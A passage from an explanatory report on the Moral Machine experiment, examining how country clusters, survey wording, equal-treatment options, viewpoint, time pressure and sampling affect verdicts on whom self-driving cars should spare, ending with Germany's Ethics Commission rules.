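The genetic result also creates a problem for the other correlations. If societies with a common history give similar verdicts, they aren't independent evidence about what causes those verdicts. Denmark, Norway and Sweden have similar laws, incomes and religious histories, and have influenced one another for centuries, so counting them as three separate cases in which strong institutions go with a certain verdict exaggerates the evidence.

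This matters for the statistical tests, which assume that each country is a separate observation. Awad and colleagues report P values between 0.0001 and 0.0025, where a P value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the two measures were unrelated. The correlation of 0.41 in the inequality analysis needs about 24 independent countries to pass the usual 5% threshold, so it would fail if the 98 countries contained only as much information as 20 independent ones. The link between individualism and sparing more lives needs about 16 independent countries, while the link between the rule of law and sparing the lawful needs about 44, which makes it much more vulnerable to this problem.

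The problem is common in this kind of research. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) reviewed the 100 most cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few controlled for it. In simulations, most of the usual controls did too little to prevent false positives. The paper also reanalysed twelve published correlations, controlling for the geographic and cultural closeness of countries, and half of the estimates became compatible with no association. This is a good reason not to rely on the P values of the Moral Machine correlations, although it doesn't show which of them would hold up under the same controls.

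Shared regional history can also produce a correlation on its own. In the invented example above, suppose A to D are in one region and E to H in another. Across all eight countries, the correlation between inequality and the preference for higher status is 0.76, because countries in the second region are more unequal and favour executives more. Within each region, the correlation is exactly 0.

The real data could contain the same pattern. Latin America is one of the most unequal regions in the world, and most of its countries belong to the Southern cluster, where respondents strongly prefer to spare characters of higher status. Inequality could be the reason, but so could anything else these countries share, including language, religion, colonial history and the social networks through which people found the site.

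Awad and colleagues say that their results hold in regressions that control for possible social, political and economic confounders, including their main country-level predictors. Such controls help to test whether inequality still matters among countries with similar institutions or incomes, but not whether it matters among countries in the same region. That would require comparing Latin American countries with one another, and European countries with one another. Without that comparison, the link between inequality and status is an interesting lead but not an established effect.

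Some countries could help test whether inequality explains the preference for sparing executives. Czechia and Slovakia have some of the lowest Gini coefficients but belong to the Southern cluster, which strongly prefers executives. If they share that preference, inequality can't be the reason in their case. South Africa has one of the highest Gini coefficients and belongs to the Western cluster, so if the explanation is right, it should favour executives more than its cluster does. Cluster membership alone doesn't show how these countries scored on status.

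Regional controls can also mislead, by removing much of a real effect. This would happen if colonial landowning made Latin America unequal, and inequality then changed how people judge the rich and the poor. Other researchers have objected that cross-cultural studies should not control for links between nations by default, and Claessens and colleagues have defended their position in a published reply. It is sensible to report the correlation both with and without the controls, and to be more confident in a correlation that also appears within regions.

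### From countries to people

A correlation between countries can differ from the correlation between people, and can even have the opposite sign. Suppose that 80% of people in one country are individualists and 20% are collectivists, and that in another country the proportions are reversed. They spare the larger group at these rates:

| | Individualists | Collectivists | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
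| Mostly individualist country | 70% | 74% | 70.8% |
| Mostly collectivist country | 64% | 68% | 67.2% |

The more individualistic country spares the larger group more often, but within both countries individualists spare it less often than their collectivist neighbours. Something else about the first country, such as its schools or laws, raises the rate for everyone there. Concluding from the national averages that individualists care more about the number of people saved would be an ecological fallacy, an unsupported inference from groups to their members.

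In the Moral Machine data, respondents in richer countries had a stronger preference for sparing lawful pedestrians, but their own income made little difference to any preference. The link with national income therefore fits better with something that rich and poor residents of a country share, such as the way its streets and police work, than with wealthy people being harsher on jaywalkers.

Even a country's actual score is little help in predicting what a particular resident will choose. Respondents spared the larger group in about 70% of cases in the countries with the weakest preference for saving more lives and about 80% in those with the strongest, so in every country the best guess is that a respondent will spare the larger group.

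## Do the country differences appear in other studies, and how large are they?

Other studies have found moral differences between countries, mostly in how many people accept a choice and less in how people rank the choices. Two large studies used versions of the trolley problem, so they can't confirm what the Moral Machine found about age, sex or social status, but they help show which moral judgments vary between countries and which hardly vary. Even where national averages clearly differ, nationality usually explains only a few percent of the variation in individual answers.

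### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

In June 2017, the Moral Machine team added a "Classic" mode to its website, with trolleys instead of self-driving cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers 70,000 people gave in its first 20 months. They included only people who had answered all three cases, and only countries with at least 200 such people.

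In each case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a man in blue can save them at the cost of one life:

- *Switch.* He diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person.
- *Loop.* He diverts it onto a side track that loops back towards the five. It kills one person there, whose body stops it before it reaches the others.
- *Footbridge.* He pushes a large person off a bridge. The boxcar kills that person and slows down before it reaches the five.

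In Switch, the death is a side effect, since the five would survive even if the side track were empty. In Footbridge, they survive only because the body slows the boxcar, and the man has to use force against his victim. Loop is in between, because the body stops the boxcar but nobody gets pushed.

On average across the 42 countries, 81% of participants chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country. Earlier evidence was weaker, especially for the small gap between Switch and Loop. Many Labs 2, an earlier project, compared the cases in 19 countries and found a statistically significant gap in only 11, partly because many of its national samples were small.

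Awad and colleagues argue that such a widespread pattern is more likely to come from basic ways of thinking than from local norms. This is plausible, but none of the 42 countries is in Africa, and everyone took part online. People in small, remote societies may answer differently. PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person* (2021) reports that the Yali were reluctant to sacrifice one person for five. Michał Białek, one of the researchers, said that the Yali might hold firm moral rules, but that they had also mentioned a fear of revenge by the victim's relatives. He added that other researchers had found strong support for the sacrifice in a remote group in Nicaragua.

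The 42 countries differed much more in their levels of acceptance than in how they ranked the scenarios. To see which differences were real, the team checked whether they shrank in countries with more participants, as differences due to chance should. The gap between Switch and Loop became similar across countries as samples grew. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied even more among countries with large samples, which suggests that culture strongly influences how people judge the push.

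The average for Footbridge is close to half and countries differ widely, so a majority almost certainly approved of the push in some countries and rejected it in others. Countries disagreed less sharply in the Moral Machine about sparing the young or the larger group, since the majority was on the same side in every country.

These data come from the Moral Machine website, so they aren't an independent check on who visits it. About 20,000 participants filled in an optional survey. Of these, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college, and on average they were fairly left-wing and secular. The team notes that this could help explain the high acceptance of the push, though other research has also found acceptance of 45% to 60% for similar cases among people born after 1990.

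### West and East

Studies of the trolley problem often compare the United States with China or Japan, and conclude that people in the West are more willing to sacrifice one person for several. Awad and colleagues found the same difference but warned that these comparisons may exaggerate it. The United States is among the Western countries most willing to accept the sacrifice, while China and Japan are among the least willing in the East. Countries also differ a lot within both regions, though more in Asia than in the West.

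The difference between the United States and China probably isn't due only to who found the website. Awad and colleagues cite an earlier survey of large random samples in the United States, China and Russia, in which Chinese participants accepted the sacrifice less often in all three cases. That survey found no such gap between Russians and Americans, but a smaller 2016 study found Russians less accepting than a group of Americans, Canadians and Britons.

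In the original Moral Machine data, the size of the gap also depends on the countries and the preference. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* reports scores from the public results map, which scores countries from 0 to 1. The preference for the young is 0.63 for the United States, 0.28 for Japan and 0.10 for China. The scores for sparing people of higher status are much closer, at 0.52, 0.37 and 0.43. Using China instead of Japan to represent the East would therefore widen the gap with the United States on age and narrow it on status.

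### Relational mobility

Awad and colleagues linked the differences in acceptance to relational mobility. Where it is low, people tend to keep the same friends and partners for life and have few chances to replace them.

Experiments have found that people put less trust in someone who approves of sacrificing one life to save several, and are less keen to have that person as a friend or partner. The proposed explanation is that losing trust is especially harmful where relationships are hard to replace, so people in such places have more reason to reject the sacrifice, or may come to find it unthinkable.

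The team acknowledges that the opposite prediction would also have made sense. Where people can choose their partners freely, they compete to be chosen, so they might be more careful to seem trustworthy.

The data supported the first prediction. Across the 23 countries with a relational mobility score, acceptance of the sacrifice tended to be higher where mobility was higher, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. These links remained when the team controlled for individualism, GDP and religiosity. But the estimates are imprecise because there are so few countries, and the 95% confidence interval for Loop runs from 0.20 to 0.79.

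Most of the effect came from Asia, where the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.95. The Moral Machine's link between inequality and status lacks this kind of comparison within a region, so the Asian result gives the explanation some support. But the published P values imply that the Asian group contained only six countries. Nearly all the other countries had high mobility and high acceptance, so they added little evidence.

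A few months later, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson reanalysed the data in *Revised analysis shows relational mobility predicts sacrificial behavior in Footbridge*. They accounted for measurement error in the country scores and for neighbouring and culturally related countries not being independent cases. Relational mobility still predicted acceptance in Footbridge, but no longer in Switch or Loop.

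Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to Claessens et al*, accepted that this could be right. Every experiment they knew of where approving a sacrifice made people trust someone less had included Footbridge or a similar case. Two studies that used only Switch found no loss of trust. Pushing someone to their death may therefore be the only one of the three sacrifices that makes a person look untrustworthy. If so, only responses to Footbridge should depend on relational mobility. But both Switch studies took place in North America, and people in Asia might react differently.

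If the new analysis is right, something else must explain why countries differ on Switch and Loop, and Awad and colleagues said they didn't know what it was. They also pointed out that the two analyses differed in many of their choices. For example, Claessens and colleagues included countries with fewer than 200 participants, which the original paper had left out. The link with Footbridge appeared in both analyses, so it is the most credible of the three.

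The link with relational mobility doesn't seem to extend to moral strictness in general. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* examined how justifiable people in different countries find four selfish acts: claiming benefits without being entitled to them, dodging a fare, cheating on taxes and taking a bribe. Relational mobility didn't predict how people judged any of these acts. If people in low-mobility societies avoided every opinion that might make them look untrustworthy, they should also have been more reluctant to excuse these acts.

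### Using the Moral Machine's clusters

*Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) tested whether two well-known findings about trolley cases hold outside the United States. A team of 140 laboratories in 45 countries collected 27,502 complete responses and grouped the countries into the Moral Machine's Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Because the team borrowed these clusters, its results can't show whether three is the right number or whether the countries in each cluster belong together.

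About 65% of the participants were women, a useful difference from the Moral Machine, whose participants were mostly men. But the average age was 26, and the participants were again mostly educated people with internet access.

Each participant read one version of the trolley problem and rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). To test the effect of personal force, the researchers compared a version in which someone uses a pole to push a man off a bridge and a version in which someone uses a switch to make him fall. In both versions the man's death is the means of saving the others, so the main difference is whether the killer uses muscle power.

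The team measured the strength of its evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if an effect exists as they are if it doesn't. The team treated anything above 10 as strong evidence for an effect, anything below 0.1 as strong evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive.

Two results replicated in all three clusters. Participants found the sacrifice less acceptable when it required personal force, and also when the victim's death was the means of saving the others instead of a side effect.

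The other finding tested was an interaction, meaning that one effect depends on the other. In the original American research, using someone's death as a means lowered acceptance more when the killer also used personal force. The table gives the Bayes factors for this interaction in the trolley cases.

| | Western | Southern | Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without people who already knew such dilemmas | 150 billion | 9.4 | 0.6 |
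| With those people included | over 10³⁰ | 3.1 million | 2.9 |

Each participant also read a similar story about a speedboat and people drowning. For that story, the evidence for the interaction was strong in the Western cluster and inconclusive in the other two clusters.

The results leave open whether people in the East combine the two considerations in this way. None of the Eastern Bayes factors was below 0.1, so the team didn't find strong evidence against the interaction either. When the researchers included all participants, they found strong evidence for the interaction in the Eastern cluster's trolley cases as well.

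Some of the uncertainty comes from how the study was run. The team had planned for 1,800 usable participants per cluster in this part of the study but got only 690 in the Southern one. The main analysis excluded 81% of all participants, for reasons such as failing an attention check or already knowing the trolley problem. More people in the Eastern and Southern clusters found the stories confusing. The speedboat story was originally written for Americans.

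Bago and colleagues expected both effects to be stronger in collectivist countries because they thought people there feel more guilt and shame about causing harm, but the planned tests were inconclusive. They also found no evidence for their prediction that people in collectivist countries accept the sacrifice less often overall.

This does not necessarily conflict with the Moral Machine, where individualism had a correlation of 0.50 with the preference for sparing more lives. In these trolley cases, saving more people always means actively killing someone, whereas in about half of the Moral Machine dilemmas, respondents could save more lives by leaving the car on its course. People in a country could care a great deal about how many lives are saved and still object to killing someone to save more.

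Individuals who scored higher on vertical individualism, an outlook that stresses competition and accepts inequality, did rate the sacrifice as more acceptable.

### Everyday risk in eight countries

More recent research suggests that countries may agree more about ordinary driving than about unavoidable crashes. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how a self-driving car should distribute risk among road users. Their preferences were very similar across countries.

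The study concerns choices such as how much room a car should give a truck or a cyclist. Suppose a car can stay close to a parked van, with a 2 in 10,000 chance of scraping it, or move towards a cyclist, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury. A program that only minimized the probability of an accident would move the car towards the cyclist, while one that also took severity into account would probably keep it near the van.

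In all eight countries, the vast majority of participants gave weight to the severity of an accident as well as its probability. The balance between the two hardly differed between countries. Participants wanted cars to allow for how easily cyclists are hurt, but no country's participants wanted to give cyclists extra protection beyond that.

Krügel (2024) explains in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that earlier research on crash dilemmas found people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but don't want to buy one themselves. The eight-country study also examined this well-known conflict, which disappeared when the questions were about everyday risk.

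Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus would be easier to reach on the ethics of risk than on the ethics of crashing. Their results support this, but they studied only eight countries, so they were much less likely to find differences than the Moral Machine, which covered 130. They also didn't ask whether a car should treat a child differently from an old person, or an executive from a homeless person, so people may still disagree about those questions.

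### How much nationality explains

A difference between two national averages doesn't show how much nationality matters for individual answers. A better measure for that is the between-country share of variance:

between-country share = variance of the national averages / total variance of individual answers

The share would be 0% if every country had the same average, and 100% if everyone within a country gave the same answer and only people from different countries disagreed.

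Suppose two countries have the same number of respondents, and 70% in one and 80% in the other spare the young. Each answer counts as 1 if the respondent spares the young and 0 if not.

1. The overall average is 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
2. Each national average is 0.05 away from the overall average, so the variance between the countries is 0.05² = 0.0025.
3. The between-country share is 0.0025 / 0.1875, or about 1.3%.

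The other 98.7% of the variance is within the two countries. Two randomly chosen people from the first country give different answers 42% of the time, and two from the second country 32% of the time, for an average of 37%. If we randomly choose one person from each country, they give different answers 38% of the time, just one percentage point more than that average.

The gap between the United States and China is somewhat smaller than in this example. The scores in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots* imply that respondents spared the young in roughly 74% of cases in the United States and 67% in China. If the two samples were the same size, nationality would explain about 0.6% of the variance in these answers.

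Across all 130 countries, the share can't be much above 3% on this question, because every national figure is between about 66% and 82%. Even reaching 3% would require about half of the respondents to live in countries at the bottom of that range and the rest in countries at the top. If the national figures were spread evenly over the range, the share would be about 1%.

These small shares could arise even if everyone within a country had the same preferences. Suppose that everyone in the first country spares the young seven times in ten, depending on details such as the traffic lights, and everyone in the second does so eight times in ten. Nationality would then fully determine how inclined a person is to spare the young, but it would explain only 1.3% of the variance in single answers, because most of the variation would come from the details of each dilemma. To find out how much compatriots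 disagree, researchers would need to compare people's average answers over many dilemmas, and Moral Machine visitors typically saw only two or three about age.

An important difference between countries can also explain only a small share of the variance. If 45% of people in one country support a rule and 55% in another do, nationality explains only 1% of the variance in their answers, but the majorities are on opposite sides. Countries probably split this way on Footbridge, since its average is so close to half.

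### Attitudes to AI in 29 countries

These figures can be compared with broader opinions about AI from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes ask people in many countries the same questions. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed the answers of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to questions about AI in the programme's 2024 module. The national institutes designed their own samples and weighted the results, so the data are a better guide to national opinion than answers from people who happened to visit a website.

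The survey asked how worried people were that AI and other machines would take over many jobs, and how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. It did not ask whom a car should spare, and we can't infer people's views on that question from these attitudes.

On average across the countries, about 60% of adults were worried about jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, but some countries were still far apart. About 43% of people in Finland were worried about jobs, compared with 82% in the Philippines.

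How a country compared with others also depended on the question. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and less comfortable with driverless cars, but close to average on robotic surgery. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most with both driverless cars and robotic surgery. People in the Philippines were the most concerned on all three questions.

The 5% to 7% is not directly comparable with the 1.3% in the worked example, because Bautista and colleagues estimated the share with a logistic model, which treats each yes-or-no answer as the result of an underlying attitude that varies continuously. The usual formula for such models gives a share of about 2.2% for the example of 70% and 80%. So nationality seems to explain more of the variation in these attitudes than in whether people in the two invented countries spare the young, but it still leaves most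 of the variation unexplained.

The share might be larger in a wider range of countries. The 29 are mostly European and include neither mainland China nor any Latin American country, so they leave out many of the places where Moral Machine verdicts were most distinctive. However, the timing of the interviews could have inflated the share. They took place between late 2022 and early 2026, when AI was changing quickly, so some of the apparent differences between countries may be differences between years.

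## How much do the verdicts depend on how the question is put?

Many people choose equal treatment when a survey includes that option. The Moral Machine didn't, so respondents who wanted cars to ignore age, sex and status still had to choose who would die. This seriously weakens the verdicts as evidence that people want cars to discriminate. It weakens the comparison between countries only if the format affected answers more in some countries than in others.

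### Adding an equal-treatment option

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed adults in the United States and Britain. The samples roughly matched each country's population in age, sex and ethnicity, and 2,352 people passed the attention checks.

Participants answered eight questions, one for each Moral Machine attribute except species. A random half of the participants could choose between only two answers to each question. On age, for example, they could say that self-driving cars should kill children and save elderly people, or the reverse. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

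When participants could only choose whether to save men or women, 87.7% chose women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

At most 2.1% of the people offered three answers wanted cars to save women. The preference for women in the other group must therefore have come almost entirely from people who would have chosen equality if they could. The 87.7% figure is also far higher than the Moral Machine's, where national AMCEs for sparing women reach only about 0.3, or 65% of cases. Even a faint preference can decide the answer when a question mentions only sex, but each Moral Machine dilemma gave respondents other things to consider, such as the traffic lights, which probably explains the lower figures.

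Bigman and Gray ran two more studies with American participants. In one, 843 people saw a third answer that did mention killing: the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the personal feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

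In the other, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of people, and the other also used age, sex, status and similar traits. Most people (89.9%) chose the first car. This result is weak evidence of what people think about age alone, because someone who wanted cars to spare children but not executives would also have had to reject the second car.

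### What the Moral Machine team replied

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published alongside the criticism, the team conceded that respondents could not explicitly ask for equality. But it argued that they could still have ignored age when they chose, and that if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have been near zero. This is true, but people who want a rule that ignores age may still save the child when forced to choose.

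The team's stronger argument was that the wording of the main study made the third answer more attractive. The first two answers contain the word "kill" and the third doesn't, though it could just as accurately say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In the study with the more neutral third answer, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

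Some of that drop may have had other causes. The two wordings went to different samples, one British and American and the other an American online panel, and people were not randomly assigned to a wording. Even with the neutral wording, equal treatment was by far the more popular choice on sex, fitness and status. The wording clearly could have inflated the majorities, but it is unlikely to have created them.

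The reply also presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors who agreed to answer more questions could set nine sliders, one for each preference. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant that age should make no difference. The team reported the settings of 585,531 people who had moved at least one slider.

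The table compares the most common answers in the two sets of data.

| | Bigman and Gray, three answers | Moral Machine sliders |
|---|---|---|
| More or fewer lives | save more | save more |
| Young or old | treat equally | save the young |
| Lawful or unlawful | treat equally; save the lawful in the neutral wording | save the lawful |
| Higher or lower status | treat equally | treat equally |
| Fit or less fit | treat equally | treat equally |
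| Women or men | treat equally | treat equally |
| Pedestrians or passengers | treat equally | treat equally |
| Staying or swerving | treat equally | treat equally |

The dilemmas and the sliders gave similar results for most attributes and clearly differed only on status. Visitors favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas, but most often set the slider to equality. The team called the preference for executives an implicit bias that its respondents would probably not want cars to act on.

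Age is the main remaining disagreement, and the slider data don't settle it. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own verdicts, so people who had just saved several children found the slider already near the baby. The team repeated the analysis with only the sliders that people had moved, but people often adjust too little from a starting point. The midpoint also wasn't labeled as equal treatment, and the respondents were the same self-selected visitors as before.

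Bigman and Gray showed that, at least in two Western countries, choosing whom to spare when forced to doesn't mean someone wants a discriminatory rule. The Moral Machine team showed that support for equal treatment depends partly on how the option is worded, and that many visitors did want age and lawfulness to count. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), which put the dilemmas to chatbots, also warns that leaving out neutral options may exaggerate some preferences. A good test of the age question would randomly assign people to several neutral wordings and start any slider at the midpoint.

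### Text, virtual reality and video

The Moral Machine's simple drawings seem to affect verdicts less than its missing option does, at least for choices about whom to spare. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) asked 85 people in Germany, mostly students, to choose which of two obstacles a car should miss. Each obstacle was a single person or animal. Some participants wore a virtual reality headset and had about four seconds to decide, while others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone saw both a realistic road scene and a written version.

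Across all conditions in this study and a second one, participants spared children about 90% of the time, females about 60% and elderly people about 10%. Using a headset instead of a screen had no clear effect, although the sample was too small to rule out an effect for age. In the second study, with 93 people, participants valued elderly people more when they saw them on a realistic road than when they read about them. Some said they found it hard to tell the elderly figures from other adults, so the difference may reflect the graphics more than participants' moral views.

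These results support comparisons between forced-choice studies, but they don't help to answer Bigman and Gray, because none of the versions offered equal treatment as an option.

The medium can matter much more when people judge a driver's conduct. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) showed everyday traffic scenes to 457 professional ethicists, half in writing and half as video clips. In one scene, a parent taking a child to school reaches a yellow light and stops or speeds up. Across versions, the parent is caring or abusive, obeys the rule or breaks it, and arrives safely or has a minor collision. Participants rated the parent's conduct from 1 to 10.

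| Difference in average rating | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character over bad | 1.06 | 3.72 |
| Obeying the rule over breaking it | −1.37 | 1.66 |
| No collision over collision | 1.97 | 0.13 |

The ethicists who read the scenes rated rule-breakers higher than rule-followers, while those who watched them rated rule-followers higher. Cecchini and colleagues had no firm explanation, and an earlier study with the same kind of text had not found the reversal. In a second study, 146 students watched scenes on a 360-degree screen. Character again had the largest effect, but obeying the rule and avoiding a collision also raised the ratings.

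The scenes had human drivers and no deaths, and the samples were mostly Western, so we can't infer from the study how the Moral Machine's results would change if its dilemmas were shown on video. But the findings are a reason for caution about the preference for sparing lawful pedestrians, since changing the format can reverse how people judge a broken traffic rule.

### Point of view and time to think

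The Moral Machine didn't tell visitors whether to imagine themselves in the car, on the crossing or watching from a distance. To test whether this matters, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues ran six online studies and a laboratory experiment using pictures adapted from the site (*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, 2019).

In the laboratory, 128 people in Denmark each made 84 choices between passengers and pedestrians. The table shows how often they sacrificed the pedestrians.

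| Point of view | Under 5 seconds | Up to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

When people had time to think, taking the passenger's view instead of the pedestrian's raised the figure by about 15 points. That is about the same as the gap between the countries with the weakest and strongest preferences for the young.

People in a hurry were more protective of pedestrians. The first online study also found this when the choice was between one passenger and one pedestrian. With five seconds to decide, 21.5% of participants sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% with thirty seconds. That result is less reliable because the researchers removed quick responders from the slow group and slow responders from the quick group, about a quarter of the sample in all. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in temperament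 as well as in the time they had. The laboratory study excluded nobody and still found a gap.

Time pressure seems to weaken the preference for sparing the young. When Sütfeld and colleagues cut the time to 1.2 or 1.6 seconds, the preference fell by roughly a third on the scale of their statistical model. Participants may have had no time to weigh the choice, or may have mistaken one figure for another. The Moral Machine had no time limit, so neither result casts much direct doubt on it, but some visitors surely clicked faster than others.

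Small details of the pictures also affected the verdicts. When Frank and colleagues moved the passenger from the front left seat to the back, the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian more than doubled, even though the car drove itself in both pictures and had no steering wheel. In another study, participants were less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on red than one on an ordinary crossing. The researchers suspected that people had mistaken the red light for the car's. When they drew the lights more clearly in the laboratory, participants became much more willing to sacrifice the jaywalker.

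### Certain deaths and certain identities

The Moral Machine assumes that the car can identify exactly who is on the road and predict with certainty who will die. Awad and colleagues called these assumptions technologically unrealistic, but needed them to keep the experiment manageable.

A real car can only estimate who is in its path and who will die. Suppose its sensors indicate a 70% chance that a figure ahead is a child and a 30% chance that it is a short adult. Staying on course has a 50% chance of killing this person, and swerving has a 60% chance of killing someone who is certainly an adult. Even if someone always spares the child in the Moral Machine, we can't tell whether she would want the car to swerve here, because her verdicts don't measure how much extra risk to an adult she would accept to protect a child.

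The verdicts also come from a time when very few people had experience of driverless cars. In their manuscript, Awad and colleagues wrote that preferences might change once such cars had killed identifiable people, and presented their data as a baseline for measuring any change.

### Who answered, and what reweighting can fix

Because most respondents were young, male and college-educated, their average can differ from the national average even if everybody answered sincerely. Post-stratification corrects for this by sorting respondents into groups, such as women over 60 with a degree, and weighting each group by its share of the population.

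Suppose 75% of a country's respondents are men, who spare the female character in 55% of cases, and 25% are women, who do so in 65%. The raw average is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 65% = 57.5%. If the population is half female, the corrected average is 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 65% = 60%.

Post-stratification barely changed the results for the United States, but it is much harder to do for other countries, because few had enough respondents with known characteristics. *Reporting Summary* (Rahwan, 2018) gives demographic information for 586,000 of 2.3 million respondents, or about a quarter. The optional demographic survey also opened four months after the site did, so many early visitors never saw it.

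Four age bands, two sexes, four income levels and four education levels make 128 groups. A country with 101 respondents, a quarter of whom filled in the survey, has about 25 people to spread across them. Researchers could use fewer groups or add data from similar countries, but adding that data would assume some of the similarity the clustering was meant to find.

Even a perfect correction can't remove the effect of an interest in technology, or of whatever makes people enjoy an online game about crashes that kill pedestrians.

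### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Many of these faults would not affect the clusters if they were the same everywhere. A country's measured AMCE can be written as

measured AMCE = AMCE without error + shared error + the country's own error

Subtracting one country's figure from another's removes any error they share. If the two-answer format added 0.1 to the preference for the young in all 130 countries, every country would keep the same z-score and the same place in the tree. A fault that doubled every country's AMCE would also leave the z-scores unchanged, because the standard deviation would double too. Faults of this kind therefore affect the clusters less than the worldwide averages.

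Error specific to one country doesn't cancel out when countries are compared. Suppose that in each of two hypothetical countries, 20% of people want cars to spare the young and always choose accordingly, while 80% want equal treatment. The two countries' verdicts can still differ if the 80% in one country respond differently from the 80% in the other when they have to choose.

| | Equality supporters who spare the young when forced | Everyone who spares the young | AMCE |
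|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 60% | 68% | 0.36 |
| Second country | 75% | 80% | 0.60 |

Both AMCEs fall within the range for real countries, about 0.32 to 0.64. The two countries would look almost as different on age as any pair in the data, even though their people want the same rule.

Careless clicking could have a similar effect. If an attribute's AMCE would be 0.50 without random clicks, it is measured as 0.45 when 10% of a country's clicks are random and 0.35 when 30% are. Random clicks weaken all nine preferences, so a country with many random clicks would look moderate about everything. This could partly explain why countries with a strong preference for saving more lives also tend to have a strong preference for saving the young. But it can't explain the clusters by itself. Southern countries have stronger preferences than others for the young, women and the fit, but a weaker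 one for humans over pets, and careless clicking would have moved all of these in the same direction.

People in some countries may be more likely than people elsewhere to choose the ends of a rating scale, which could distort comparisons of slider settings or of ratings from 1 to 9. The main Moral Machine task had no scale, so this habit couldn't affect it directly.

Language and internet access are harder to dismiss. Awad and colleagues report that two bilingual native speakers worked on each translation and checked it by translating it back. But the site was only in English for its first months, and later added Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Speakers of Turkish, Hindi or Indonesian always needed a second language to use it. Respondents from Turkey, India and Indonesia may therefore have been more educated or cosmopolitan relative to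 their compatriots than respondents from the United States were relative to theirs. Low internet access would add to this difference, and checking the translations would not reveal either problem.

The team's check on the written descriptions also largely rules out the possibility that some countries looked more decided because more of their visitors read them. Visitors who opened the descriptions had stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures. The worldwide results kept the same direction and order whether people used a phone or a computer, and when the team counted only first sessions, before visitors had seen how they compared with others. These device and first-session checks support the worldwide averages, but they don't show that the device used or seeing the comparison had the same effect in every country.

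No published study seems to have offered the equality option in all three clusters. Bigman and Gray tested only the United States and Britain, both in the Western cluster. They argued that the Moral Machine does not detect a wish for equality in any culture, but accepted that the preferences themselves may vary between cultures. The published slider results combine all countries.

This gap matters because equal treatment was the most common answer in both sets of data for five of the nine preferences behind the clusters: status, fitness, sex, pedestrians or passengers, and staying or swerving. These five supply five-ninths of the variation in the clustering. They include the Western cluster's most distinctive preference, for staying on course, and three of the Southern cluster's, for higher status, women and the fit. Differences between countries on these preferences could reflect how many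 people reject equal treatment, or only how people who accept it break a tie. Asking representative samples in, for example, the United States, Japan and Brazil the same neutrally worded questions would help show which.

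## What do the laws on self-driving cars say about whom to spare?

No country appears to have written into law its own people's preferences about whom to spare. Germany and the European Union forbid self-driving cars to weigh lives according to personal characteristics. Their rules fit the equal treatment that most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose, but conflict with Moral Machine verdicts, which favoured the young in every country. Elsewhere, official rules mostly set a general standard of safe driving. Countries also differ on traffic rules and on who pays for accidents, and these differences can change who gets hurt even though the rules don't rank people.

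### The German Ethics Commission

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission of 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules. The report came out more than a year before the Moral Machine results, so the members weren't responding to them.

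If a crash is unavoidable, rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to animals or property where this prevents injury to a person. Moral Machine respondents in Germany and elsewhere broadly agreed, since sparing humans over pets was their strongest preference. But rule 7 covers any injury, not just death. It implies that a car should run over a dog to save a person from a broken arm, and the Moral Machine did not include choices like this.

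The members had some doubts about this rule, because damage to property can also hurt people. A car might hit a road tanker and cause an oil spill, or cut off a large city's electricity. They adopted the simple rule anyway, because engineers could implement it and it would probably do the most good in most cases.

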